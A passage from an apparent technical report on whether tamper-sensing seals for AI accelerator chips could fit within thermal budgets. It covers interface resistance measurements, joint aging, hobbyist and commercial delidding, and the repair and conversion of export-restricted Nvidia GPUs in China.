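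Plastic meshes work in other products because the heat flux is lower. Sealed security modules draw far less power than an AI accelerator, and at 1 watt per square centimeter the same plain film adds only 2 K. An H100 at 700 watts produces about 86 watts per square centimeter, so any given layer raises its temperature a little over half as much as it raises Rubin's.

Higher power does not make a seal harder to fit if the silicon area grows in proportion. Tom's Hardware's *Frore's new LiquidJet coldplates are equipped to handle the spiralling power demands* lists 4,400 watts for Feynman, a later Nvidia generation. At that power, the thermal resistance budget for the whole path would fall to about 0.011 K/W, but a chip with proportionally more silicon would have the same heat flux, so each layer would add the same number of degrees. A seal would become harder to fit if makers ran out of room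 to add silicon and packed more power into each square centimeter, which Bizo expects to happen within a few years.

### Why the joints matter

Placing a separate sheet between a bare die and its cold plate adds a second interface, because there is now one on each side of the sheet. A 50-micrometer silicon sheet raises the die temperature by about 8 K in total, and the added interface causes more than nine tenths of that increase.

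The joint's thermal resistance of 0.05 cm²·K/W is an assumption, and laboratory measurements vary with the material and the pressure. The joint would add 3 K at 0.02 cm²·K/W and 15 K at 0.10 cm²·K/W. Any plausible error in the conductivity of silicon would change the temperature estimate much less.

In a project review for the US energy research agency ARPA-E, HP (2025) called thermal interface material "the Achilles heel of cold plates". HP attributes the layer's poor thermal resistance partly to the chip and its surroundings expanding by different amounts as they heat up, a problem that grows with the size of the chip. The IEEE EPS roadmap also warns that larger, more warped packages make the resistance of thermal interfaces less certain. A seal that meets its thermal target on a small test chip could therefore miss it on a full-size accelerator.

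HP worked with several Nvidia engineers on a design that bonds silicon containing tiny coolant channels directly to the GPU. The conference paper *Thermal-Mechanical Modeling of Package Reflow* explores soldering cold plates to chips with indium to eliminate several layers of interface material. Both approaches place solid material against the chip and aim to remove the joint between them. A silicon or metal seal bonded to the die in the same way might add only a degree or two to the chip's temperature, but it would have to survive the same stresses as the package expands.

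### Hotspots and spreading

The calculation so far assumes that every square centimeter produces the same heat, but real chips have hotspots. Frore claims its latest cold plate can handle hotspots of up to 770 watts per square centimeter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Diamond-infused watercooling coldplates for 2,300W Nvidia Rubin drop temps*. That may be more than Rubin produces, but it gives an upper figure for the calculation.

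If heat flowed straight up from a hotspot at 770 watts per square centimeter, every number in the table would be about five times as large. One extra interface would add 39 K and the silicon sheet 3 K. The temperature drop across the existing path would increase from 50 K at the average flux to more than 250 K. Working accelerators do not get anywhere near that hot, so much of the heat must flow sideways before it leaves.

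Engineers often make a rough estimate of how much this helps by assuming that heat spreads outward at 45 degrees as it rises through a good conductor. Heat from a hotspot one millimeter square under half a millimeter of silicon would then cover a two-millimeter square at the top of the die, four times the original area. If the hotspot produces 770 watts per square centimeter and the rest of the die produces 150, the flux above the hotspot falls to about 305 at the top of the die, and an extra interface there raises the temperature by about 15 K. For a hotspot three millimeters across, the flux falls only to about 500, and the interface adds 25 K. The temperature rise therefore depends on the hotspot's size as well as its intensity, and makers rarely publish either.

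These figures probably overstate the temperature rise a little, because a poor conductor above the die makes more heat spread sideways through the silicon. Even so, an extra joint appears to raise the temperature at a hotspot by two or three times as much as the average calculation predicts. The hottest point on the chip sets the limit, so a designer has to allow for the rise there.

An added layer can also make a chip cooler by spreading its heat. Frore's newest plate has diamond wafers in its base, positioned over the hotspots. Diamond conducts heat several times better than copper, and Climate Control News reports that the wafers lower the hotspot temperature by a further 10°C. A seal that included a good spreader could offset some of the temperature rise caused by its joints, but it would cost more.

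For the same reason, a seal adds fewer degrees above a lid than below it. If a lid spread Rubin's heat evenly over 30 cm², the heat flux at its upper surface would be 80 W/cm² and another joint would add 4 K instead of 7.5 K. But some processors also limit the temperature of the lid, or case. Bizo puts this limit at around 80°C or above today and expects it to fall to 60°C or lower for some future products. With 45°C coolant, a 60°C limit would leave 15 K for everything above the lid, and the joint would take up more than a quarter of that.

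### Colder coolant or less power

Adding the silicon sheet and its joint would make the chip about 8 K hotter. An operator could offset this by supplying coolant at 37°C instead of 45°C, because in the formula each degree of cooler coolant cancels a degree of added heating. *LiquidJet Nexus*, a Frore Systems product page, describes the same trade in the other direction, offering customers either a GPU that runs 8°C cooler or coolant that enters at 53°C.

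Colder coolant is less convenient because data centers have to use chillers, which are refrigeration machines, more often. At 45°C, Parker explains, the liquid can often shed its heat to outdoor air through dry coolers, which are large radiators that evaporate no water. When the air is too warm for that, the operator has to run chillers. Nvidia's head of data center cooling says the company's reference design needs them for perhaps 1 percent of the year in some climates. To use Parker's two examples, designing for 37°C would increase that share slightly in the Scottish Highlands and much more in Phoenix.

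A chiller's coefficient of performance is the amount of heat it moves per unit of electricity. At a coefficient of 6.7, a chiller uses about 15 percent as much power as the chips it cools. This adds substantially to annual electricity use if the chiller runs all year, but only slightly if it runs for a few hot weeks. Colder coolant is an established option, as Bizo notes that some supercomputers require coolant no warmer than 32°C. That limit would leave room for the temperature rise across the silicon sheet and its joint, plus another 5 K.

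The other choice is to run the chip at lower power. To stay at 95°C with 45°C coolant, a Rubin with the silicon seal would have to drop from 2,400 watts to about 2,060. At Nvidia's more efficient default of 1,800 watts, the sealed chip would reach only about 89°C. An operator already using that setting could add the seal without changing the coolant or slowing the chip, at least based on the average figures. With the best polyimide film and a joint, the limit would be about 1,150 watts, less than half of the original 2,400.

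### What a hotter chip costs

An operator could also leave the coolant and power settings alone and let the chip run hotter, as long as it stayed under its temperature cap. Nvidia's Parker writes that performance does not degrade with 45°C coolant, because the cold plates keep the chips within validated limits. Frore argues that heat wastes power even well below the cap. Both can be true, because a chip can run at full speed while drawing more electricity than a cooler one would. Mackie, in *Thermal Interface Materials (TIMs) in Advanced Electronics*, also notes that processors are more efficient and reliable at lower temperatures.

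The extra electricity is mostly leakage, the current that passes through transistors even when they are switched off. Frore says that leakage roughly doubles with every 10°C rise, while switching power increases by about 2 percent. Hotter chips also need a higher voltage to hold their speed. According to Tom's Hardware, a GPU has tens or hundreds of temperature sensors, and its firmware lowers the voltage and clock speed as the chip nears its limits.

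Frore Systems' white paper *Chip to Chiller*, released in July 2026, sets out the financial case. It measures efficiency in tokens per watt, where tokens are the pieces of text that a language model produces. It estimates a gain of about 15 percent for each 10°C of cooling and says that improving the whole cooling path could yield more than 30 percent. The company's press release, *Burning Cash* (2026), attributes 6 to 12°C of cooling and a 10 to 25 percent gain to Frore's own cold plate.

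The paper's largest single gain comes from removing Rubin's lid and the graphene beneath it. Tom's Hardware reports that this lowers the junction temperature by up to 20°C in Frore's model and raises tokens per watt by up to 35 percent. When Frore compared a lidless package using a phase-change material with a lidded one using liquid metal, the arrangement Nvidia reportedly chose, the lidless package's advantage fell to 14°C and 28 percent.

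All of these results come from an analytical model. Frore put published or assumed figures for Rubin into the temperature formula, along with its own estimates of how different cold plates perform. Frore sells cold plates, which are worth more to customers if heat is expensive. The basic physics is sound, but the size of the gains deserves some scrutiny.

Leakage alone does not quite explain Frore's gains. If leakage makes up 23 percent of a chip's power, cooling the chip by 10°C halves the leakage and slightly reduces switching power, which gives Frore's 15 percent. The next 10°C saves only half as much leakage as the first, so the total gain for 20°C should be about 25 percent, compared with Frore's 35. The lower voltage that a cooler chip needs could explain some of the difference. Frore's gains are also uneven, ranging from about 1.5 percentage points per degree to just over 2.

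Frore's figures for one of its products give a similar ratio. Tom's Hardware's *Frore shows off LiquidJet Nexus coldplate for Nvidia Vera Rubin* reports a 6°C drop and a claimed 10 percent increase in token generation compared with rival liquid cooling. These are also vendor claims, so they do not independently confirm the model.

If Frore's 15 percent per 10°C also holds in reverse, a silicon seal that made the chip 8 K hotter would reduce its tokens per watt by about 11 percent. That falls between Petrie and Aarne's rough limits on added cost, 5 percent under regulation and 20 percent with high-level political support. Electricity is only part of the cost of running an accelerator, so 11 percent less output per watt would not necessarily raise costs by 11 percent. But where the power supply limits how many chips a site can run, which Frore says is increasingly common, the operator would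 also lose output. At such a site, colder coolant or a bonded seal without the extra joint could be well worth the effort.

### How much of the budget the lid already uses

Frore's 20°C is 40 percent of the 50 K budget. This suggests that if Nvidia already gives up that much to have a lid, it could build a tamper sensor into the lid with little further rise in temperature.

However, the 40 percent is an upper estimate. Frore's own model gives 14°C, or 28 percent, with liquid metal. In TSMC's tests, a package could shed about 30 percent more heat without its lid. If the temperature limits were the same, the lid and its extra joint made up about 23 percent of the total thermal resistance, which would be about 12 K of Rubin's budget. Bizo's more general range of 5 to 10°C is 10 to 20 percent. About a quarter seems a fair estimate for Rubin, based on TSMC's measurements and a vendor's model.

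Probably less than half of this temperature rise comes from the lid itself. Two millimeters of copper would add about 7.5 K if the heat flowed straight through, and less once the heat spreads out. Much of the rest comes from having two joints where a lidless package has one. A sensor inside the metal would leave those joints as they are, so it could add very little to the temperature if its insulation was very thin. One micrometer of silicon dioxide would add about 1 K, whereas five micrometers of plain polyimide would add more than 60 K. Wires around the rim of the lid, away from the main flow of heat, would add almost nothing, but they would protect only the edge.

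The lid and its joints already use the lid's share of the temperature budget, so none of it is spare. A sensor that fits within them would add little, but one that needs a third joint would add about another 7.5 K below the lid or 4 K above it.

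## What laboratory tests show about thin thermal interfaces

The estimate that an extra joint makes Rubin 7.5 K hotter is based on an assumed thermal resistance of 0.05 cm²·K/W. Laboratory measurements of real joints range from slightly below that to about 13 times as much. The differences come from the material, how well it covers the die, how flat the surfaces are and how long the joint has been in use.

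### How engineers measure a joint

Laboratories usually measure joints with a thermal test chip, a silicon die that has heaters and temperature sensors in place of processing circuits. Engineers build it into a realistic package, clamp a cooler on top, apply a known power and wait for the temperatures to settle. They then divide the temperature difference across the joint by the power and multiply by the area of the die.

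*The Unique Role of Thermal Test Vehicles (TTV) for TIM Characterization* (Abo Ras, 2025) describes test chips sold by the German company Berliner Nanotest. One is 24.9 millimeters square, has 16 temperature sensors and can produce 2,000 watts, or about 320 watts per square centimeter. This is more than twice the average assumed for Rubin. Nanotest also planned a 4,000-watt version with either one die or four. A developer could use these chips to test a sealing film at realistic power without risking an accelerator.

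A simpler method, the ASTM D5470 standard, presses the material between two metal bars and measures the heat flow with sensors along them. The bars are flat and parallel, so the results tend to show a material's best-case performance.

Either way, the result is the sum of three resistances:

joint resistance = thickness ÷ conductivity + contact resistance at one surface + contact resistance at the other

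A layer of grease 30 micrometers thick that conducts 5 W/m·K has a thermal resistance of 0.06 cm²·K/W, excluding contact resistance. Most tests report only the sum of the two resistances. *Simultaneous measurement of pressure-dependent bulk and interfacial thermal properties* (2026) describes a newer laser technique that measures them separately and tracks how each changes with pressure.

### What the measurements found

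In *Thermal Performance of High Thermal Conductivity TIM for Large Advanced Package*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the Taiwanese packaging company SPIL compared three thermal interface materials under the lid of a large package. They built three samples with each material, using a 24.9-millimeter test die with 100 heaters and 100 sensors. They ran the die at 100 watts against a cold plate fed with 20°C water, while a pneumatic rod at 45 psi (0.31 megapascals) held the package in place.

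The average thermal resistance from the die to the top of the lid was 0.107 K/W with a silicon-based material, 0.039 K/W with graphite and 0.009 K/W with a metal alloy. Subtracting the reported resistances of the die and lid, then multiplying by the die's area of 6.2 cm², gives about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.04 cm²·K/W for the joints alone.

The alloy did best even though its layer was the thickest, at about 300 micrometers. It covered 95 percent of the die and formed a chemical bond with the surfaces. The silicon-based layer covered only about 70 percent and the graphite 65 percent, so with either material roughly a third of the die had no proper path for heat.

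The alloy figure is also the least certain, because the total temperature difference at 100 watts was only 0.9 K. If the 2-millimeter lid was copper, it could account for up to 0.008 K/W, four times what Lin and colleagues subtracted for it. The joint's actual thermal resistance may therefore be lower than 0.04.

Nagrani and Marconnet (2025), in *A New Accelerated Method to Characterize Degradation of Thermal Interface Materials*, measured the thermal conductivity of three commercial greases at 3.9 to 5.6 W/m·K. They give 20 to 50 micrometers as the usual thickness in processor packages. *Thermal Interface Materials*, an industry summary from the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, gives values for graphene-filled grease and for indium, a soft metal. The table combines these figures and shows how much the temperature would rise across each joint at 150 watts per square centimeter.

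| Joint | Resistance (cm²·K/W) | Temperature rise at 150 W/cm² | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon-based material, about 80 µm | 0.65 | 97 K | Lin and colleagues |
| Graphite, about 90 µm | 0.23 | 34 K | Lin and colleagues |
| Metal alloy, about 300 µm | 0.04 | 6 K | Lin and colleagues |
| Grease, 20–50 µm, without contact resistance | 0.04–0.13 | 5–19 K | Calculated from Nagrani and Marconnet |
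| Graphene-filled grease | 0.03–0.04 | 5–6 K | Edge AI and Vision Alliance |
| Indium foil, 50 µm, without contact resistance | 0.006 | 1 K | Edge AI and Vision Alliance |

The assumed 0.05 is thus reasonable for a metal joint or a thin layer of good grease, but much too low for the graphite pad as Lin and colleagues tested it. They did not test phase-change film, which melts into the gap when it first gets hot. Abo Ras lists it for the same places and thicknesses as grease, so its resistance should be similar if its conductivity is. Liquid metal can fill gaps as grease does and conducts heat far better, but it can leak, and most such metals would short any exposed wiring they reached.

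Lin and colleagues also found that the silicon-based and graphite materials in their packages conducted heat about 40 percent less well than the vendors' data sheets indicated. They then simulated a different package, about 5,000 square millimeters in area, with a thermal resistance limit of 0.05 K/W from die to lid. Graphite met the limit when they used the vendor's conductivity value, with a resistance of 0.035 K/W, but the measured value raised the resistance to 0.058 K/W. A seal designer who relied on catalog values for a film could also underestimate its thermal resistance.

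### Lidded and bare packages compared

The thermal resistance that a lid adds varies widely from one experiment to another. In *High Efficiency Polymer based Direct Multi-jet Impingement Cooling Solution* (2023), a thesis by Tiwei Wei, jets of liquid struck the top of the package directly. Each test chip produced 50 watts, and the coolant flowed at 1 liter per minute. The resistance above the logic chip was two to three times as high with a lid as without one. The lid and the material under it added about 0.45 cm²·K/W. There was no cold plate to press down, so the experiment did not test the effect of clamping pressure.

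TSMC found a much smaller difference in a 2021 experiment on a CoWoS package designed for up to 2 kilowatts. According to the abstract on TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* page, the thermal resistance from the transistors to the surroundings was 0.064 K/W with a lid and interface material, and 0.055 K/W with liquid cooling the silicon directly. Coolant flowed at 40 milliliters per second in both cases, and the abstract gives no clamping pressure. Both totals are more than twice the limit for Rubin. The rest of the path evidently accounted for most of the resistance, which made the lid's effect look small.

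These two numbers have since circulated as if they were new. *Breaking the Thermal Wall* (Nenni, 2025) attributes them to TSMC's 2025 cooler, along with a temperature rise of less than 63 K at 2.6 kilowatts. That rise implies a thermal resistance of about 0.024 K/W, so the figures cannot all describe the same heat path.

TSMC's later tests with cold plates are the closest match to a current accelerator. In those tests, the package shed about 30 percent more heat without its lid. The percentage depends on the other thermal resistances between the chip and the coolant. Wei's jets cooled so well that the lid and its joint made up most of the remaining thermal resistance, and a seal would likewise make up a large percentage on a chip with an excellent cooler. The added resistance in cm²·K/W is therefore more useful than a percentage for comparing seals.

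### Flatness and pressure

The substrate shrinks more than the silicon as a newly assembled package cools, which bends the chip into a shallow dome. Abo Ras found that the dome's height on one test chip fell from 153 micrometers at 30°C to 99 at 93°C and 79 at 124°C as the chip's heaters warmed it. In a separate test, a stiffener ring did little to flatten the chip, but soldering the package to a circuit board lowered the dome from 120 to 60 micrometers.

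The first chip's shape therefore changed by 54 micrometers between 30 and 93°C, which is more than the thickness of many grease joints. An extra 54 micrometers of grease at 5 W/m·K would add 0.11 cm²·K/W, or about 16 K at Rubin's average flux. Clamping flattens the package and should reduce this effect, but a sealing film that fits a cold chip perfectly will fit differently once the chip is running.

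Uneven pressure has a similar effect. Baraya, Buchling and Tunga (2025), in *Effect of Pressure-Dependent TIM Thermal Resistance on Thermal Performance of First-Level Packages*, modeled packages where pressure varies more than tenfold across the die. A simulation that assumes uniform joint resistance can badly underestimate the peak temperature. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Harris tilted the surfaces against each other by up to 0.6 degrees, which changed the resistance of every material tested. Even a 50-micrometer film covering only one side of a 25-millimeter die could tilt the cold plate by about 0.1 degrees.

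A film with raised wires or a folded edge would also concentrate the clamping force there, leaving less for the rest of the die. Some materials perform poorly at low pressure. Pads with upright graphene fillers, for instance, need more than 20 psi to keep their contact resistance low, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance.

### How joints age

Each time a chip heats and cools, the parts around the joint expand and contract by different amounts, squeezing and shifting the material between them. Grease can creep out at the edges, which engineers call pump-out, or its liquid can separate from its solid particles, and either process leaves gaps.

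Nagrani and Marconnet sped this up mechanically by squeezing a small disc of grease between a heated sapphire window and a cooled steel bar, then widening and narrowing the gap once every five seconds. They used an infrared camera to look for voids through the window. With the largest movement, 200 micrometers, and a starting pressure of 0.075 megapascals, the thermal resistance of one grease rose about fourfold after 4,320 cycles over six hours. At twice that pressure, it rose by only about 20 percent.

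A joint that began at 0.05 cm²·K/W and aged in the same proportions would run about 1.5 K hotter in the better case and 22 K hotter in the worse one. With smaller movements at the higher pressure, the resistance fell, probably because the grease spread and pushed trapped air out of the joint. Pressure therefore protects a joint as well as thinning it, so a seal that took up part of the clamping force could shorten the life of the grease beside it.

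The number of voids was a poor measure of lost cooling. The thinnest of the three greases flowed back into its gaps and had almost no voids at the end, yet its thermal resistance rose by the largest proportion. The other two lost more material, but much of the loss was in the center, where the ring-shaped heater sent little heat through the joint. On a real chip, a void over a hotspot would matter most.

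In *Experimental characterization of thermal grease degradation between warped mating surfaces* (2026), Kulkarni, Gronowski and Marconnet repeatedly switched a heater on and off under curved surfaces and filmed the grease through a transparent lens. The grease degraded severely when the joint was thinnest in the center, where the local pressure was highest. It generally lasted better when the center was thickest, because the narrowing gap toward the edges held the grease in.

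A seal with a sensor patch in the middle of the die would thin the grease there, and that arrangement aged worst. A sensor around the rim would leave the grease thickest at the center, which might help it stay in place, but the thicker layer would make the chip hotter from the first day. Kulkarni and colleagues recorded what the grease looked like but not its thermal resistance, so the size of either effect is unknown.

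Other materials age too. In *Development of an Extremely High Thermal Conductivity TIM for Large Electronics Packages* (2020), ultrasound images showed voids and peeling in a gel joint after 1,000 hours of hot storage with no power switching, so heat alone can damage a joint.

None of these experiments included a tamper-sensing film in the joint. O'Gara and colleagues found that existing protections had not been extensively tested on high-performance chips, which suggests that no one has published such a test at kilowatt power. The nearest equivalent is a simulation in *Thermal-Mechanical Modeling of Package Reflow*, which added a copper-tungsten layer to an indium joint to try to reduce stress. The layer made little difference to the stress and increased the thermal resistance, so the best design left it out. A seal would also add thermal resistance, and its security benefit would have to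 outweigh that.

### Coolers that remove the joint

Coolers that bring liquid to the silicon avoid all of these problems. Microsoft reported in *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) that its etched channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise by 65 percent. On a chip that currently uses the full 50 K budget, that reduction would leave a rise of 17.5 K. Microsoft gives the result as a ratio and cautions that it varies with the chip and workload, so it can't be converted into a power limit.

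Microsoft's prototype cooled a server running a simulated Teams meeting, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft successfully develops new microfluidic chip cooling system*. A company executive said the next step was to test reliability. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's In-Chip Microfluidics Technology Resets the Limits of AI Cooling* lists large-scale manufacturing and industry standards as other unsolved problems.

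TSMC's version, with pillars on the backs of the dies, fits more closely into an existing production line. According to Semiconductor Engineering, TSMC protects the pillars with a temporary layer during packaging, then seals around the dies and attaches a manifold that distributes the water. One test package shed more than 3,000 watts of evenly spread heat with 40°C water flowing at 10 liters per minute. It handled up to 250 watts per square centimeter and passed early reliability tests. Warping remained a problem because it changed how the water flowed between the lid and the dies.

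The technology is still some way from routine use. Nenni expected TSMC to be able to commercialize it by 2027. TrendForce's *TSMC Eyes Chip-Level Microchannel Cooling as AI System Power Could Rise* reports that TSMC was still looking toward chip-level microchannels as a response to rising power at the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in 2026.

A third design keeps the chip's back flat and sprays it with water. Electronics Cooling's *In-Package Direct-on-Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid-Compatible Manifold* (2025) reports a resistance of about 0.1 cm²·K/W from the heated surface to the water, at 2.5 liters per minute on a 1 cm² heater. This figure replaces the resistances of both the joint and the cold plate. The developers also made a steel manifold to fit an older Nvidia V100. It rests on the package's stiffener ring, and a rubber O-ring or gasket seals in the water. They were still working toward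 1,000 watts.

These coolers create more thermal margin than any seal would need, but they leave no joint to put a film in. A plastic film on the wet silicon would insulate it from the water much as it would from a cold plate, and a film over etched channels could block the flow. Sensing wires would have to be built into the silicon or the chamber around it. Researchers at Georgia Tech have built silicon cooling fins that handle more than 300 watts per square centimeter and have electrical connections running through them. They built the connections to link chips, but the design shows that wires can cross a layer of coolant.

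TSMC has tested coolers attached through silicon oxide or liquid metal, as well as direct water cooling, according to LJ Device's *TSMC Mulls On-Chip Water-Cooling for Future High-Performance Silicon*. An oxide bond is thin and solid, and a chipmaker might bury a sensor in it, but only during manufacture.

### From hours on the bench to years in service

Five years of continuous operation is nearly 44,000 hours for an accelerator. The gel test lasted 1,000 hours, or six weeks, and Nagrani and Marconnet's lasted six hours. Nagrani and Marconnet have not yet worked out how many ordinary heating cycles their mechanical cycles represent, so a fourfold rise on their rig can't be converted into years of use. Short tests can mislead in either direction. Abo Ras reports a joint that worsened and also partly "cured" itself over 1,000 cycles between 30 and 100°C, which took about 11 hours.

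The small number of samples is a separate problem. The thermal resistance of Lin and colleagues' three graphite joints ranged from about 0.15 to 0.29 cm²·K/W, which amounts to a temperature difference of more than 20 K at Rubin's average flux. An operator with 100,000 accelerators needs to know how bad the worst few joints will be. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one joint in 1,000 fails, a laboratory would have to test about 3,000 joints with no failures.

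Operators of unsealed accelerators can manage some of this uncertainty by watching for hot chips and replacing old grease. On a sealed accelerator, replacing the grease could mean breaking the seal. The thermal interface therefore has to last as long as the accelerator, or at least until the next authorized opening. The published tests are too short to show which materials could last that long.

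## What routine lid removal shows about lids as barriers

Owners of desktop processors have been taking the lids off their chips for more than a decade. Most do it to cool the chip rather than to reach its circuits, but they have also tested how well an ordinary metal lid keeps people out. The evidence is case reports from hobbyists, reviewers and a company that sells delidded processors. No one seems to have recorded every attempt, so the reports are better evidence of what people can do to a lid than of how often they succeed.

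### Why owners take lids off

Processor makers usually glue the lid to the substrate around its rim and fill the space between the lid and the die with thermal paste or solder. Tom's Hardware's *Ryzen 9000 delid leads to first Zen 5 death* explains that a lid over paste generally comes off more easily, while a soldered lid takes great care to remove. Once the lid is off, the owner can clamp a cooler directly onto the die, which removes one thermal interface. Some owners only want better material under the lid and put a lid back on afterwards.

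PC Perspective's *Lapping, Delidding, and Liquid Cooling to Tame Intel 13th Gen Thermals* (2023) reports an independent test of an Intel Core i9-13900KS, run at full load for ten minutes at a time in a 23°C room with fixed pump and fan speeds. Sanding the lid flat cooled the hottest cores by at most 3°C. Removing the lid and fitting a water block from EKWB cooled the hottest core by 13°C. Fitting a cheaper block from Iceman instead lowered the package temperature by 24°C.

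A reader objected that the reviewer had not fixed the voltage or clock speed, so the load differed between runs. The processor drew over 360 watts with its lid on and about 350 with the Iceman block. That difference of about 3 percent could explain only 2 or 3 of the 24 degrees. The interface material is a bigger complication. The reviewer used ordinary paste on the lid and liquid metal on the bare die, so the test measured the combined effect of removing the lid and changing the material.

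Other tests show that the material matters a good deal. The YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips put liquid metal and a slightly larger replacement lid on a Core i9-12900KS. Cibean's *This cheap mod makes the Core i9-12900KS run 9 degrees cooler* reports that the temperature fell by about 9°C, compared with the 15°C the lid's seller advertised. HotHardware's *Intel 14th Gen Core i9-14900K CPU Delidding Reveals A Cool Surprise* reports a drop of up to 13°C on a similar chip, also tested with a lid. In PC Gamer's *I performed brain surgery on my CPU to lower its temperature*, a first-time delidder got a drop of 15 degrees with the original lid back in place.

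Many of the best-known results come from Roman Hartung, a German overclocker who publishes as der8auer. In 2022 he measured a 20°C drop after removing the lid from a Ryzen 9 7900X, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ryzen 9 7900X Delidded*. Tom's Hardware's *Delidded AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D runs 23 degrees cooler* describes a test in which he used the same liquid cooler before and after removing the lid, and the chip also drew about 20 watts less without it. Hartung has a commercial interest in these results because he is a managing director of Thermal Grizzly, which sells delidding tools and delidded processors, but the independent tests found similar temperature drops.

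| Processor | What changed | Temperature drop | Tester | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core i9-12900KS | New lid and liquid metal | About 9°C | Linus Tech Tips | Cibean |
| Core i9-14900K | Delidded, tested with a lid | Up to 13°C | Hartung | HotHardware |
| Core i9-13900KS | No lid, liquid metal, EKWB block | 13°C | Reviewer | PC Perspective |
| Core i9-13900KS | No lid, liquid metal, Iceman block | 24°C | Reviewer | PC Perspective |
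| Ryzen 9 7900X | No lid, new interface material | 20°C | Hartung | Tom's Hardware |
| Ryzen 9 9950X3D | No lid, stock settings | 23°C | Hartung | Tom's Hardware |

The larger drops are close to the 20°C that Frore models for Rubin, even though Rubin draws nearly seven times as much power. Heat flux helps explain this. The 13900KS die covers about 2.6 square centimeters, so 350 watts is roughly 135 watts per square centimeter, not far below the 150 assumed for Rubin. A lid and its extra joint should therefore raise the temperature of either chip by a similar amount.

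### From hobby to product

The company Silicon Lottery delidded customers' processors for seven years before it closed in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Trick or Treat?* gives several reasons for the closure, including the growing use of solder under lids, which made delidding riskier and less beneficial. For example, Hartung destroyed three of AMD's early Ryzen 7 chips, which had soldered lids, before he delidded one successfully, and TechPowerUp reports that it ran only 2°C cooler.

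The trade in delidding equipment grew as processors began to run hotter. By 2023, when Intel's fastest desktop chips were reaching 100°C, PC Perspective observed that large cooling brands had started selling equipment for a procedure some people had considered reckless. EKWB's delidding tool cost $85.99, and the Iceman block cost $77. A year earlier, Hartung had to make his own tool for AMD's new Ryzen 7000 chips. The version he later sold also fits the next generation.

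Thermal Grizzly now sells processors already delidded. For one of the first, the Ryzen 7 9800X3D, it bought chips from a German retailer, removed the lids in batches and tested each processor, according to *The ultra-rare Ryzen 7 9800X3D now available delidded for $599* (Tom's Hardware). The price was about $100 above AMD's list price. The buyer also gets the original lid and a USB stick with a microscope image and test results. The company's July 2025 data sheet lists three delidded models (Thermal Grizzly, 2025). The August 2026 edition lists six AMD and Intel models and cites temperatures up to 20°C lower (Thermal Grizzly, 2026).

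One of the newer models, the Ryzen 9 9950X3D2, costs €1,199, or about $1,400, compared with a US list price of $899. European sales tax may account for part of the gap. Club386's *Thermal Grizzly now offers delidded AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 CPUs* adds that putting the original lid back on voids Thermal Grizzly's warranty because the risk of damage is high. Thermal Grizzly recommends its own replacement heat spreaders instead.

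Delidding voids the AMD or Intel warranty, so Thermal Grizzly offers its own 24-month warranty on the delidded processors it sells. Its *Manufacturer's Warranty, Warranty, and Guarantee* excludes physical damage to the silicon, any damage to the package's circuit board and damage from liquid metal on nearby components. The company is thus confident that its chips work when shipped and will keep working if undamaged, but it does not guarantee that a bare die will survive the customer's handling.

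### How often the chip breaks

Neither Thermal Grizzly nor any of the reviewers gives a failure rate. The reported losses tend to come from early attempts on new designs. Tony Yu, an experienced overclocker, was among the first people to delid a Ryzen 9000 chip. Photographs in Tom's Hardware show a cracked die with some of its material stuck to the lid. The HotHardware writer has delidded "a few dozen" Intel processors but does not say how many broke.

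Thermal Grizzly's price puts a rough upper limit on the share of chips it breaks during delidding. Suppose the company pays list price, about $499, for each 9800X3D and sells the delidded chip for $599. If it broke one chip in six, selling the other five would barely cover the cost of all six. The extra $100 also has to pay for labor, testing and warranty claims, so the true loss rate is probably well below one in six. This estimate is for one familiar design, handled by specialists with purpose-built tools.

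Some failures are temporary. PC Perspective's reviewer had to discard the first results with the EKWB block because uneven pressure sent a couple of cores above 90°C within seconds. Remounting the block fixed the problem.

### Delidding, repair and conversion in the AI trade

Tom's Hardware, citing Frore, reports that some large cloud operators are exploring the use of delidded Rubin GPUs. The report does not name the operators or describe any deployment. The gain that Frore models makes the motive plausible, but exploring the idea does not mean that operators will run thousands of altered chips. Operators that large might also be able to order packages made without lids, in which case they would not need to remove any.

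The evidence that independent technicians handle accelerators is firmer. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes about a dozen firms in China that mostly repair H100s and A100s. The US bans exports of both chips to China, and Nvidia cannot legally repair them there. One firm has a test room that can hold 256 servers and fixes up to 500 AI chips a month, charging $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. Another says it can handle 200 a month and charges about a tenth of the original price.

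The work includes diagnosing circuit boards and memory and replacing broken parts. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and that some of the chips in China have been running around the clock for years. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically."

Reuters does not report that these firms remove lids, and they would not need to on a bare-die H100. But Chinese traders said demand was moving to the B200, which has a lid, so repairers may soon gain experience with lidded accelerators too. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found independent shops in China that salvage valuable silicon components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs.

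Factories in China also rebuild gaming cards for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes workers moving the GPU and memory chips from a card to a more compact board with a different cooler. One factory rebuilt more than 4,000 cards in December 2023, mainly for public enterprises and small AI labs, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The factories test the rebuilt cards under heavy load, but TechPowerUp's *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* (2023) notes that outsiders do not know how many GPUs the process ruins.

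The trade has continued with other cards. In August 2026, *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080* (Niederste-Berg) reported that many RTX 4080s were on sale in China with 32 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. In October, *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (Spider's Web, 2026) reported that the newer RTX 5090 was scarce partly because cards were being converted en masse. An estimate that thousands of cards are converted each day is much less certain because, as *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (Fox and Lion, 2026) points out, it depends on leaked footage.

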